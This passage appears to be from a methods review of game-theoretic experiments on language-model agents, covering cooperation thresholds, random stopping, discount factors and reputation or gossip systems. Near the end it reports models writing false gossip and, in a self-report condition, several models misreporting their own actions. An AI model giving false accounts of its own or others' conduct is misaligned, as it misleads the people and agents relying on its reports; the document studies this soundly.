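Tewolde and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give a threshold of (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. Pal and colleagues use the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give the same threshold, (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A two-way donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 has T = 5, R = 4 and P = 0, so its threshold is c/b = 0.2. If an experimenter keeps γ at 0.4 but switches from this donation game to either of those prisoner's dilemmas, agents can no longer sustain mutual cooperation.

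The same formula gives the prediction missing from Pal and colleagues' experiment, which varies the amount x that a player gives up by cooperating, while its partner gains 10. The threshold for the continuation probability is x/10. If the prompt had stated a continuation probability of 0.8, self-interested players could have sustained mutual cooperation only up to x = 8.

Grim gives the lowest possible threshold for steady mutual cooperation because it is the harshest punishment available. More forgiving strategies can require more patient players. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once and then return to cooperation, earning T and then S instead of R twice. This is unprofitable only if γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is still 0.5 with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 but rises to 0.67 with 5, 3, 1 and 0. With the second set of payoffs, a player that always defects against Forgiver earns 5 and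 1 in turn, which pays more than steady cooperation whenever γ is below 1, because 5 + γ is then more than 3 + 3γ. Pal and colleagues accordingly find that Claude Sonnet 4's Forgiver strategy stops being an equilibrium as soon as the game has any chance of ending. So a model can cooperate where cooperation is an equilibrium and still use a strategy that a self-interested opponent would exploit.

### Defection where agents could cooperate

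Universal defection remains an equilibrium even when γ is above the threshold, so defecting there can be rational, but only for an agent that is pessimistic about the others. Suppose a donor thinks there is a probability p that the others reward good standing, and that otherwise nobody will ever give. Under the forgiving rule above, a donor that refuses loses one future gift, so giving is worthwhile when pγb ≥ c. This requires p to be at least 0.20 at γ = 0.99 and at least 0.40 at γ = 0.5. If a refusal instead excludes the donor permanently, a much smaller p is enough at γ = 0.99. Future cooperation is then worth 199.5 to the donor, not counting the cost of the first gift, so a probability of about 0.5 per cent justifies giving.

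Low cooperation in this condition could therefore mean that agents miscalculated or that they expected little from one another. To tell which, an experimenter can place one model among scripted agents that give only to those in good standing, and let it watch them for a few rounds. If a patient agent still refuses to give after that, low expectations of the others are no longer a good explanation.

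### Rational cooperation before a known end

The prediction for games with a known end has the opposite weakness, because cooperation in the early rounds can be rational. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) tried to explain why people in experiments so often cooperate for a while even when they know how long the game will last. They kept the players self-interested but let one suspect that the other might be playing tit-for-tat.

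In a two-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, whether to cooperate in the first round depends on how likely the partner is to reciprocate. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. The player will defect in the second round in any case. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating first earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. Against a defector, cooperating first earns 0 + 1 = 1, while defecting twice earns 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperating first therefore gains 2 with probability q and loses 1 with probability 1 − q, so its expected payoff is at least as high when 2q ≥ 1 − q, or q ≥ 1/3.

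In longer games, cooperation can be worthwhile even when the partner is less likely to play tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds, a player can cooperate until its partner defects, and defect in the last round regardless. Against tit-for-tat, this strategy earns 32, compared with 14 for constant defection. Against a partner who always defects, it earns only 1 less than constant defection. It therefore does better on average if q, the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat, is above 1/19, or about 5 per cent.

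Kreps and colleagues proved the stronger result that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. The limit exists because a self-interested partner also has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, since revealing its selfishness would end the cooperation. In the two-way donation game with q = 0.1, their formula limits defection to about the last 38 rounds, provided that no other equilibrium is better for the players. They note that the limit is loose, so cooperation may last longer. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

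Uncertainty about the length of the game can have a similar effect. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the number, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An experimenter who wants a true finite condition should therefore tell every agent the number of rounds and that all agents have received the same information.

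None of these complications apply to the last round, as Pal and colleagues point out. When they announced exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine and defected in the tenth, while the other four models cooperated throughout. They take the early cooperation as a sign that none of the models used backward induction. The argument of Kreps and colleagues offers another explanation for GPT-5, since a self-interested player that expects its partner to reciprocate would also cooperate until the last round and then defect. The other four models gave up points by cooperating in the last round, which no belief about their partner could justify.

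The same reasoning applies to gossip. When the end is known, a donor may still give early if it thinks later donors will reward a good reputation, even though doing so would not benefit them. GPT-4o Mini gave often in Zhu and colleagues' game with a known end, and many of those gifts may have raised the giver's own payoff if its copies would have refused a donor with a bad reputation. Only a gift in the last round is certain to be over-cooperation. With one donor per round and five runs, Zhu and colleagues had five such decisions for each model. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 96 per cent of its 180 decisions, which means it refused about seven times. Those refusals could include all five last-round decisions, so the average cannot show whether it ever gave in the last round. A better test would start a model in the final round, with a prepared history, and repeat this many times.

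### When a refusal comes back to the donor

Zhu and colleagues' proof that donors should defect without gossip (Proposition 3.3) assumes that the other agents respond only to public information. But their agents also remember their own experiences, and the rules allow an agent that has been refused to refuse somebody else.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that a group can sustain cooperation even when each agent knows only its own experience. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, sets out the argument for a group of agents that software pairs at random in each round and that never learn who their partners are. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone from then on. A single defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the agent that started it.

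Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, calculate a defector's payoff from the number of cooperators it can expect to meet. The deterrent can be strong in a group of four. Suppose the agents play the two-way donation game and A defects against B, earning 5. In the next round, A meets B again with probability one-third and earns nothing. Otherwise A and B each exploit one of the two remaining cooperators, and after that everyone defects. However long the game lasts, A can expect to exploit only two cooperators in total, earning 10 before discounting. By cooperating, it would have earned 4 in every round. With discounting, cooperation is better for A when γ is at least about 0.38.

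The agents must also be willing to pass the punishment on, and they won't be if they are too patient. If B keeps cooperating for now, it slows the collapse of cooperation and leaves more cooperators to exploit later. In this group of four, B prefers to defect only if γ is no higher than 0.9. Kandori avoided this problem by assuming that an agent loses a lot when it cooperates with a defector. Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the group grows, and that a single mistake destroys cooperation for good.

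Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed both limitations. In one version, a public random signal occasionally grants an amnesty, and all agents return to cooperation. This makes the punishment mild enough for agents to carry out. In another version, without a signal, agents treat one long game as several interleaved games. With 20 games, for example, rounds 1, 21 and 41 belong to one game and rounds 2, 22 and 42 to the next, and a defection in one game doesn't affect the others. At γ = 0.99, the weight on the next round of the same game is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which lies between 0.38 and 0.9. Ellison also showed that cooperation can survive small amounts of noise.

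The result does not carry over directly to every game. In a market, a buyer cheated by one seller may gain nothing by refusing to trust the next, so it has no reason to spread the punishment. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) found a more elaborate strategy that works in such games if the community is large enough and its members are patient enough.

These results show that Zhu and colleagues' proof is incomplete, but their conclusion may still hold because of their rule that no pair meets twice. Kandori and Ellison let partners meet again by chance, so a finite group can play forever. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, a finite group must eventually stop, and agents that know this can use backward induction. In an unlimited population with random pairing, a chain of refusals would almost never return to the agent that started it. A self-interested agent should defect in either case, but the proof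 needs an explicit assumption about the size of the population.

The experiment itself fits neither case neatly. Zhu and colleagues' first game had nine agents, which can form 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs, and it ran for 36 rounds. Only one pair played at a time, so agents did not switch roles in step and every pairing was available. The second game had five agents, which can form ten pairs, and it ran for ten rounds. In both games, the supposedly endless version stopped when no new pairings were left and it could not have continued. The prompt did not say how many agents there were, so an agent could reasonably have believed that the game was endless. But with gossip available, an agent could count the names in the log and work out that the game had to end.

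An agent might also have imagined a small group that played forever, in which its refusal to give could lead others to refuse until someone refused the agent. Giving without gossip would then be rational if the agent was patient enough and expected refusals to spread this way. Camera and Casari found that people can sustain cooperation even in anonymous groups, so this is more than a theoretical possibility. However, most of their participants punished selectively, whereas Kandori's strategy requires players to defect against everyone. A gift without gossip is therefore good evidence of over-cooperation in a small group, but less conclusive than a gift in a known last round.

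Kamecke (1997) showed in *Rotations* that a different pairing rule can prevent any repercussions. The experimenter splits the agents into two equal groups and seats one group in a circle. Each member of the other group is paired with a seated agent and moves on by one place after every round, so no chain of partners can lead back to the agent that started it. However, the game can last only as many rounds as there are agents in each group, so 36 rounds would need 72 agents.

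Rotation suits a condition in which the game has a known end. For a game with an open end, an experimenter can stop play at random and create a new agent whenever an existing one runs out of partners. The experimenter can then truthfully state in the prompt that no pair meets twice and that the game has no fixed length.

### What each condition predicts

The table gives the prediction for agents that care only about their own payoffs. The rows on public records and gossip use b = 5 and c = 1.

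| Condition | Prediction | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Known end, last round | Defection | Very firm, because it holds whatever the agent believes about others |
| Known end, earlier rounds, with gossip or a fixed partner | Defection | Weak if the agent suspects that others reward cooperation |
| New partner every round, no public information | Defection | Firm with rotation or a very large group, but less so in a small group of patient agents with no known end |
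| Open end, public records or gossip, γ = 0.1 | Defection | Very firm, because no future reward could cover the cost |
| Open end, public records or gossip, γ = 0.5 | Cooperation or defection | Depends on whether agents discount by turn or by round |
| Open end, public records or gossip, γ = 0.99 | Cooperation or defection | Firm that agents can sustain cooperation, but silent on how often they will |
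| Open end, fixed partner, payoffs of 3, 2, 1, 0 or 5, 3, 1, 0 | No steady mutual cooperation below γ = 0.5, and either outcome from 0.5 upwards | Firm for Grim, while more forgiving strategies may need a higher γ |

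## Setting the horizon: known endings, random stopping and discounting

Whether cooperation benefits an agent depends on how much future play it expects, and a model gets that information only from its prompt. An experimenter can announce the last round, state the probability that the game stops after each round, or write a discount factor into the prompt. A stopping probability and a discount factor are interchangeable in theory, but a model may respond to one and not the other because each requires it to interpret something different.

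### What the model has to understand

If the prompt announces exactly ten rounds, the model must track the current round and recognize that the tenth is the last, which is easy. Deriving a reason to defect in earlier rounds as well requires the full chain of backward induction.

If the stopping probability is 20 per cent, the model must work out that the expected length of the game is 1 divided by that probability, or five rounds. It must also take into account that the probability stays the same however many rounds have been played, so the expected number of further rounds is the same in round 10 as in round 1.

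A discount factor is an instruction to value later payoffs less, whereas a stopping probability is a rule of the game that makes later payoffs less likely. With a discount factor of 0.5, the model should treat 5 units two turns from now as worth 1.25 today, even though the software will award all 5. With a continuation probability of 0.5, the same 5 units have an expected value of 1.25, because only a quarter of games get that far. Experimenters who study people mostly use random stopping, since they cannot make a participant care less about money earned ten minutes later.

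### Random and fixed games of equal expected length

Games with an uncertain end often last longer than games with a known one, so a difference in cooperation could come from the number of rounds. Pedro Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), an experiment on people, addressed this by pairing each random-ending game with a fixed-length game of the same expected length. Continuation probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75 give averages of 1, 2 and 4 rounds, so the fixed games had those lengths.

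Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six models the same design in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. Their prompt followed the original instructions closely, even describing each model as a UCLA undergraduate and explaining the random ending as the roll of a die. Four agents per model played in each session, and a rotation scheme prevented one match from affecting later ones. The table shows cooperation rates in per cent, with gaps calculated before rounding.

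| Continuation probability / fixed length | People: random end | People: fixed end | Gap | Models: random end | Models: fixed end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 round | 9 | 10 | −1 | 33 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.5 / 2 rounds | 27 | 10 | 17 | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| 0.75 / 4 rounds | 38 | 21 | 16 | 38 | 24 | 14 |

The top row is a control. A game that continues with probability 0 is a one-round game, so only the description differs. People responded alike to the two descriptions and cooperated more with a random end only when more rounds were possible. The models cooperated 17 points more with the random-end description even when no second round was possible, and the gap did not grow when one was. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about the future triggers cooperation in the models. Their data support the stronger claim that the wording could account for the models' entire average response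 to random endings.

The average also hides large differences between models. Each model made 32 decisions per version of the one-round game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 12 times under the fixed description and all 32 times under the random one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 8 to 20. Together they account for 32 of the 33 additional cooperative choices. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated at most once in either version. However, these two also cooperated less than 5 per cent of the time at a continuation probability of 0.75, so the experiment cannot show whether they would ever cooperate for a future reward.

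With the payoffs in this experiment (100, 65, 35 and 10), steady mutual cooperation needs a continuation probability of at least 0.54. The models' average cooperation rate did not change when the probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, which crosses that threshold. This counts against the models slightly less than it seems to, because two players can also take turns exploiting each other, which averages 55 points a round and is an equilibrium from about 0.38. The step from 0 to 0.75 crosses both thresholds, and over that range cooperation rose from 9 to 38 per cent among people and from 33 to 38 per cent among the models.

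Anyone who repeats this design should compare first rounds as well as averages, because every game has exactly one first round, whatever its length. The average over a four-round game also includes a last round in which nobody has a reason to cooperate.

### Asking about the last round directly

Studies that use matched games still compare decisions across different games, whereas *Revisiting Strategic versus Non-Strategic Cooperation* (Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, 2012) compares decisions within the same game. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and the end was random. They could make their choice depend on whether the current round turned out to be the last, which distinguished strategic cooperators, who cooperate only if the game continues, from people who cooperate either way. The second mover already knows the partner's move, so guesses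 about that move cannot explain a difference between the choices for a last round and a continuing game. Reuben and Suetens found that strategic cooperation was the most common kind.

This method suits language models well because an experimenter can copy a conversation exactly. At any point in a game, the experimenter makes two copies and adds a sentence to each, stating in one that this is the last round and in the other that at least one more round will follow, after which the usual stopping rule applies again. The history, partner and payoffs are identical, so comparing the copies isolates the effect of being told that the game will continue. The experimenter also gets a last-round decision at every point in every game, whereas an ordinary ten-round game provides only one per player.

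Pal and colleagues ran a simpler version across games, in which each model played against itself and the other four. When the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. In the games of exactly ten rounds, the only difference was that GPT-5 defected in the last round.

The average cooperation rate almost hides these last-round defections. The 15 pairings involve 30 players, six of them copies of GPT-5. Each copy defects once, so the 300 decisions include six defections and the average falls only from 100 to 98 per cent. In the last round alone, the rate falls to 80 per cent overall and from 100 to 0 for GPT-5. Researchers who tell models when the game ends should therefore report last-round cooperation separately, and by model. Two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, split in the same way in the last round of de Melo and colleagues' games.

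### Changing the stopping probability

Pal and colleagues also replaced "several rounds" in their standard prompt with a stated stopping probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, and estimated each model's strategy again.

| Model | Change as stopping becomes more likely | Is the strategy an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None, always Forgiver | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None, always Grim | Yes, at all four values |
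| GPT-4o | Irregular, between Grim and win-stay, lose-shift | Yes, except at 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Less cooperation in the first round and after mutual cooperation | No |
| GPT-5 | Less cooperation after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection | No |

Pal and colleagues regard Gemini and GPT-5 as the most sensible models because both cooperated less as the continuation probability fell. Yet neither played an equilibrium strategy, while Llama, which ignored the probability, always did. This was possible because, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a self-interested agent can play Grim whenever the continuation probability is at least 0.5, and the lowest of the four tested was exactly 0.5. Llama's constant behaviour therefore does not show whether it understands stopping probabilities, which only a condition below 0.5 could have tested.

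Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did go below it. They used the same payoffs and stated stopping probabilities of 10, 25 and 75 per cent, so the continuation probabilities were 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Two copies each of an OpenAI model and a Gemini model joined twenty scripted agents, such as tit-for-tat and Grim, and every agent played every other. The software actually ended matches at random, with a cap of 30 rounds. Fewer than 5 per cent of matches would be expected to reach that cap even at the lowest stopping probability.

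Gemini cooperated less when matches were expected to be shorter, as a self-interested player would, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this persistence as catastrophic in hostile environments, and in one tournament Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals, including the OpenAI agent. Gemini's shift is better evidence of a response to incentives than results from a sweep that stays above the threshold.

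It has weaknesses as a measurement, though. Each tournament ran only once. The population changed over five phases as successful agents multiplied, so after the first phase an agent with a 75 per cent stopping probability faced different opponents from one with a 10 per cent probability. A drop in cooperation may therefore partly reflect less cooperative opponents. The first phase offers the fairest comparison because the mix of agents was the same. Only the more advanced pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, was tested at 75 per cent.

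A model that mentions the stopping probability may still use it incorrectly. In one match with a 25 per cent chance of stopping after each round, Gemini's stated reason for defecting was that the game might soon end. But with these payoffs, a 75 per cent chance of another round is enough for self-interested players to sustain cooperation.

### A discount factor in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues changed the discount factor in the prompt of their open-ended donation game without changing the game's length. With b = 5 and c = 1, agents can sustain cooperation at a discount factor of 0.99, but at 0.1 no future reward can cover the cost of a gift. The table gives the percentage of turns in which donors gave. Agents could gossip throughout, and the known-end column is for a discount factor of 0.99.

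| Model | Known end | Open end, 0.1 | Open end, 0.5 | Open end, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 1 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 4 | 36 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 27 | 90 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54 | 24 | 1 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 52 | 65 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 50 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 96 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini behave almost exactly as incentive-aligned agents should. GPT-4o Mini gave every time at 0.1, which is over-cooperation under any interpretation of the game.

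Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are more puzzling. They never gave when the end was known but gave about half the time when the discount factor was 0.1, although a self-interested player would give in neither case. They would have looked strategic in an experiment that varied only the announced end, and largely indifferent to incentives in one that varied only the discount factor. These figures are rough, since each comes from five runs and Gemini's standard errors exceed 20 points, but the pattern is a good reason to vary the horizon in more than one way.

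In the 0.5 column, the prediction depends on whether agents discount by turn or by round, so Llama 4 Maverick's 1 per cent and o4-mini's 97 per cent could both be correct.

The prompts may also have helped the models in the known-end condition. Zhu and colleagues' standard set-up included a short hint about how to find an equilibrium. The hint was to use backward induction for a known end and to check whether a single deviation would raise a player's payoff for an open end, so the two conditions differed in the hint as well as the horizon. The comparison without the hint covers only open-ended games, where DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still always gave, while Llama 4 Maverick fell from 94 to 58 per cent. If the known-end games carried the hint too, some models may have defected there because the prompt suggested backward induction, which is the argument for defecting. Rerunning those games without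 the hint would test this.

### Why CoopEval found no effect, and then the wrong one

The results of CoopEval seem to contradict all this. Tewolde and colleagues told the models that the prisoner's dilemma would continue after each round with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The probability made little difference with fixed partners, but with changing partners and visible records, the models did better when the game was more likely to end.

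Their payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each act of cooperation lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the cooperation rate, which lets us convert their average payoffs into cooperation percentages.

| Condition | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| Changing partners, with the partner's own record | 54 | 41 | 32 |
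| Changing partners, with the records of earlier partners too | 47 | 36 | 41 |

For fixed partners, the threshold with these payoffs is 0.5, and all three values are well above it. A self-interested agent that expects its partner to reciprocate should therefore cooperate at both 0.7 and 0.9, so the flat result is compatible with either full sensitivity to incentives or none. Tewolde and colleagues present the result as a replication of Pal and colleagues, but this is true for only some of the models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did respond.

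The fall from 54 to 32 per cent is harder to explain, and Tewolde and colleagues call it counterintuitive. Part of it may come from how they calculated the averages. They played a fixed number of rounds, 15 in the main experiments, instead of stopping games at random, and weighted each round by the chance that a randomly stopped game would have reached it. In a long game, this gives the first round a weight of 30 per cent when the continuation probability is 0.7, but only 10 per cent when it is 0.9.

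Suppose that agents cooperate 80 per cent of the time in the first round and 30 per cent afterwards, whatever the prompt says. The weighted average is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45 per cent at 0.7, and 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 = 35 per cent at 0.9. The reported rate falls by 10 percentage points although no agent has changed its behaviour. A gradual decline over several rounds would produce a larger drop.

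The models did behave somewhat like this. With changing partners, they cooperated less with an agent that had just cooperated than with one that had no history yet, which suggests that cooperation started high and then declined. With fixed partners, cooperation was high overall, so there was less room for a decline and the weighting would matter less. This would explain the pattern in the first two rows, but not the small rise at the end of the third. Only the round-by-round rates could confirm this explanation.

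Weighting the rounds is legitimate because, as Tewolde and colleagues warn, a plain average over 15 rounds would score the agents on a different game from the one in their prompt. But a weighted average measures how much the agents earned. To find out whether they behaved differently at 0.7 and 0.9, an experimenter has to compare the same round in both conditions.

### Where the stated future and the real one part

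Several of these studies described one game and ran another, which can matter in different ways.

Stopping an open-ended game after a fixed number of rounds gives every condition the same number of decisions. This does not harm the decisions as long as the agents cannot tell, but it distorts the payoffs. In Zhu and colleagues' game, agents that always gave earned a discounted return of 15.44 over the 36 rounds. If the game had continued as described to the agents, the return would have been about 200. The measured payoff therefore includes less than a tenth of the return that made giving worthwhile. An agent that stopped giving shortly before the cutoff would score higher than one that followed its interests in the game it was told about. The same problem affects any experiment that uses scores from truncated games to decide which agents survive.

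A fixed length can also make the prompt hard to believe. If the prompt states a continuation probability of 0.7, fewer than 1 in 100 games should reach round 15. An agent that reaches it has good reason to think the stated probability is wrong and to expect the game to continue for longer than the experimenter intended.

Agents notice this more easily if they can see a round counter. Tewolde and colleagues' prompt stated how many rounds the agent had already played. With a constant stopping probability, that number carries no information about when the game will end, but a model may still act as if the end is near or as if the game will stop at a round number such as 10 or 20. Because the agents saw only the last three rounds of history, the experimenters could have left the counter out. A quick test is to present the same recent history with the counter at 4 and again at 14. If the model's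 choice changes, it is not treating the stopping risk as constant.

Zhu and colleagues' discount factor raises a different difficulty, because it appeared in the prompt and the final scoring but not in the game itself. Whether the factor was 0.1 or 0.99, each gift added 5 units to the balance the recipient saw. A model that kept giving may have misinterpreted discounting, or it may have responded to the displayed balance rather than the instruction to give it less weight.

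The average scores can also mislead readers. At 0.1, GPT-4o Mini's agents averaged a discounted return of 1.92, mostly because of agents that happened to receive a gift first. Its agents that started as donors ended at about −0.5 and would have done better by refusing from the start. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's agents averaged 0, so comparing only the averages makes the generous GPT-4o Mini look more successful.

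Shrinking the payoffs each turn would make the discounting real, but with a discount factor of 0.1, a gift worth 5 units would be worth only 0.05 after two turns, and models handle fractional payoffs badly. Random stopping is better, provided the software implements it and the prompt states it. A prompt that omits the number of turns, like the one Pechon-Elkins and Chun at first misjudged, does not create a known end.

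The main drawback of real random stopping is noise. At a stopping probability of 10 per cent, games average ten rounds, but one in ten ends after the first round and about one in 25 lasts more than 30. An experimenter can randomly draw a list of game lengths before the experiment and use the same list for every model and prompt. The agents still face the stated risk, and differences between models no longer depend on which models happened to get the long games.

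### A sweep that crosses the threshold

A useful sweep has continuation probabilities on both sides of the threshold and none too close to it. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would work. Another advantage of these payoffs over 5, 3, 1 and 0 is that taking turns exploiting each other has the same threshold as steady cooperation, so it cannot sustain cooperation at lower values. The experimenter should add a game announced as a single round to check, as Dal Bó did, that it produces the same behaviour as a continuation probability of 0.

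A model may defect above the threshold because it distrusts its partner. The experimenter can rule this out by using a scripted partner that plays Grim and telling the model so. Cooperation is then the best choice at 0.6 and 0.8, rather than just a possible one, and defection is the best choice at 0.4 and below, so a self-interested model should switch between 0.4 and 0.6. In the two-way donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold drops to 0.2, so the same model should cooperate at 0.4. A model that only reacts to the phrase "a 40 per cent chance" would behave the same way in both games.

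Tewolde and colleagues' sweep covers the newest models described here, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but all of its values lie on one side of the threshold. The sweeps that cross the threshold used older models, such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Models from the same company have differed as much as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did, so an experimenter using a current model should run the sweep on it before relying on any of these figures.

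## Adding reputation and gossip

A donor that will never meet its partner again can benefit from giving only if later partners find out. An experimenter must therefore decide what those partners learn and who tells them. These conditions are harder to vary cleanly than the horizon, because a message about an agent's conduct may change its behaviour even when the message cannot affect its payoffs.

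### How much the next partner learns

Experimenters can choose among five levels of information.

| Level | What a donor knows about its partner | What this adds | What may distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | A baseline in which giving does not pay | In a small group, a refusal may still come back to the donor |
| Binary mark | One sign, such as 1 or 0 | An incentive with almost no language | Agents may disagree about what the mark means |
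| Recent actions | The partner's last few moves | Facts that the donor can weigh for itself | A justified refusal can look like a selfish one |
| Partners' histories | Those moves, and how the agents on the other side had behaved before | A way to tell punishment from selfishness | The prompt becomes much longer and harder to follow |
| Free-text gossip | A witness's account and opinion | Reasons, warnings and shared standards | Messages can be false, and the prospect of comment may prompt politeness |

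At every level except "none", the information can come from the software, which is always accurate, or from a witness, which can make mistakes or lie.

Politeness is the most serious of these problems for a study of motives. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often behave better when others will talk about them. A model whose partner will publish a comment may give because people usually do in that situation, rather than to receive a gift later. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperation they observed may depend partly on assumptions about reputation, punishment and politeness that the models learned in training.

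In one experiment, five copies of GPT-4o Mini played a prisoner's dilemma that they knew would end after ten rounds. Adding gossip raised cooperation from 23 to 84 per cent. Politeness is only one possible explanation, because cooperating in early rounds can be rational even when players know which round is the last.

### How ALIGN works

Zhu and colleagues built a framework called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network) for these experiments. In each interaction, an actor makes a choice, and a witness sees the choice and writes a public message about it. Everyone else is the audience and sees only the message. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness.

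Each agent has two modules that use the same language model with different prompts. The action module decides whether to give, based on the agent's own memory and the full log of gossip. The gossip module chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of fewer than 150 words. Agents also write short reflections on how to pursue their objective, which they can read in later rounds. Without these reflections, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped giving altogether, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 98 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent.

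Each run of the donation game uses nine copies of one model, and each copy makes four giving decisions. Zhu and colleagues set the models to give the most repeatable answers.

In the comparison condition, the agents kept the same action module but could not gossip. In the open-ended game, six of the eight models never gave, while GPT-4o Mini gave 36 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8 per cent.

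The prompts in both conditions include an "Accountability Notice". With gossip, donors read there that the recipient will publish a message that all future agents can see in the log. Without gossip, they read that nobody else will observe their action. Agents need these facts to work out their incentives, but the word "accountability" also suggests that donors have a duty and must answer for how they meet it. A heading such as "Information" would avoid this.

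Without gossip, a model can respond to incentives in one game and not in another. o4-mini agents never gave in the donation game without gossip. In Zhu and colleagues' market, however, o4-mini sellers supplied high-quality goods 82 per cent of the time without gossip and 83 per cent with it, although low quality always raised a seller's payoff by 1. Gossip did affect o4-mini buyers, who chose the more expensive customised products 72 per cent of the time with gossip and 27 per cent without it.

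### What the witnesses wrote

Most models praised donors that gave. When a donor refused, reasoning models mostly criticised it, while chat models mostly wrote neutral comments. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models use gossip more actively to deter defection.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because models that nearly always gave produced few refusals for agents to comment on. The cooperation rates imply about 108 refusals among the reasoning models, about 104 of them from Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accounts for roughly three-quarters of the refusals among the chat models, so the comparison is largely between two reasoning models and one chat model. The gap almost disappeared in the prisoner's dilemma version, where reasoning models took a negative tone towards defectors 42.6 per cent of the time and chat models 38.2 per cent.

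Some messages were false. A recipient running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused. A Qwen3-235B agent accused a donor of defecting when the donor had given, and advised others not to cooperate with that donor. Zhu and colleagues describe such errors as occasional and note that cooperation often stayed high despite them.

This is compatible with self-interest. Suppose that the next donor gives only if the latest report about its partner is favourable. Let h be the chance of a favourable report after a gift and f the chance of one after a refusal. A gift now raises the chance of receiving one next time by h − f, so it pays when

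(h − f)γb ≥ c.

With b = 5, c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, h − f must be at least 0.20. If witnesses misreport gifts and refusals equally often, giving is still worthwhile as long as they misreport less than about 40 per cent of the time.

An experimenter can measure h and f because the software records what every donor did. They should assess what each message claims separately from its tone, since a neutral report of a refusal gives later donors the same fact as an angry one. If h − f falls below the threshold, the condition no longer gives agents the intended incentive.

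### Marks instead of messages, and donors that report on themselves

Zhu and colleagues tested whether language matters by replacing each message with a 1 or 0. In one version, the agents had no agreed meaning for the two digits. In another, they all knew that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a negative one. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the written gossip and also let donors report on their own actions, truthfully or not. The table gives percentages for the open-ended donation game.

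| Model | Gave, with written gossip | Gave, mark without agreed meaning | Gave, mark with agreed meaning | Gave, with self-reports | Honest self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 20 | 99 | 94 | 97 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 19 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi-K2 | 73 | 3 | 56 | 22 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 87 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 99 | 100 | 92 | 91 |
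| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 10 | 81 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 26 | 47 | 71 | 90 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals cannot fully replace written gossip. However, most of the drop in giving occurs because agents have not agreed on what the signals mean. Averaged over the eight models, giving falls from 86 per cent with written gossip to 43 per cent with unexplained signals, but reaches 77 per cent when agents share a meaning. The remaining gap comes from four models, and for each of them it is small relative to the variation between runs.

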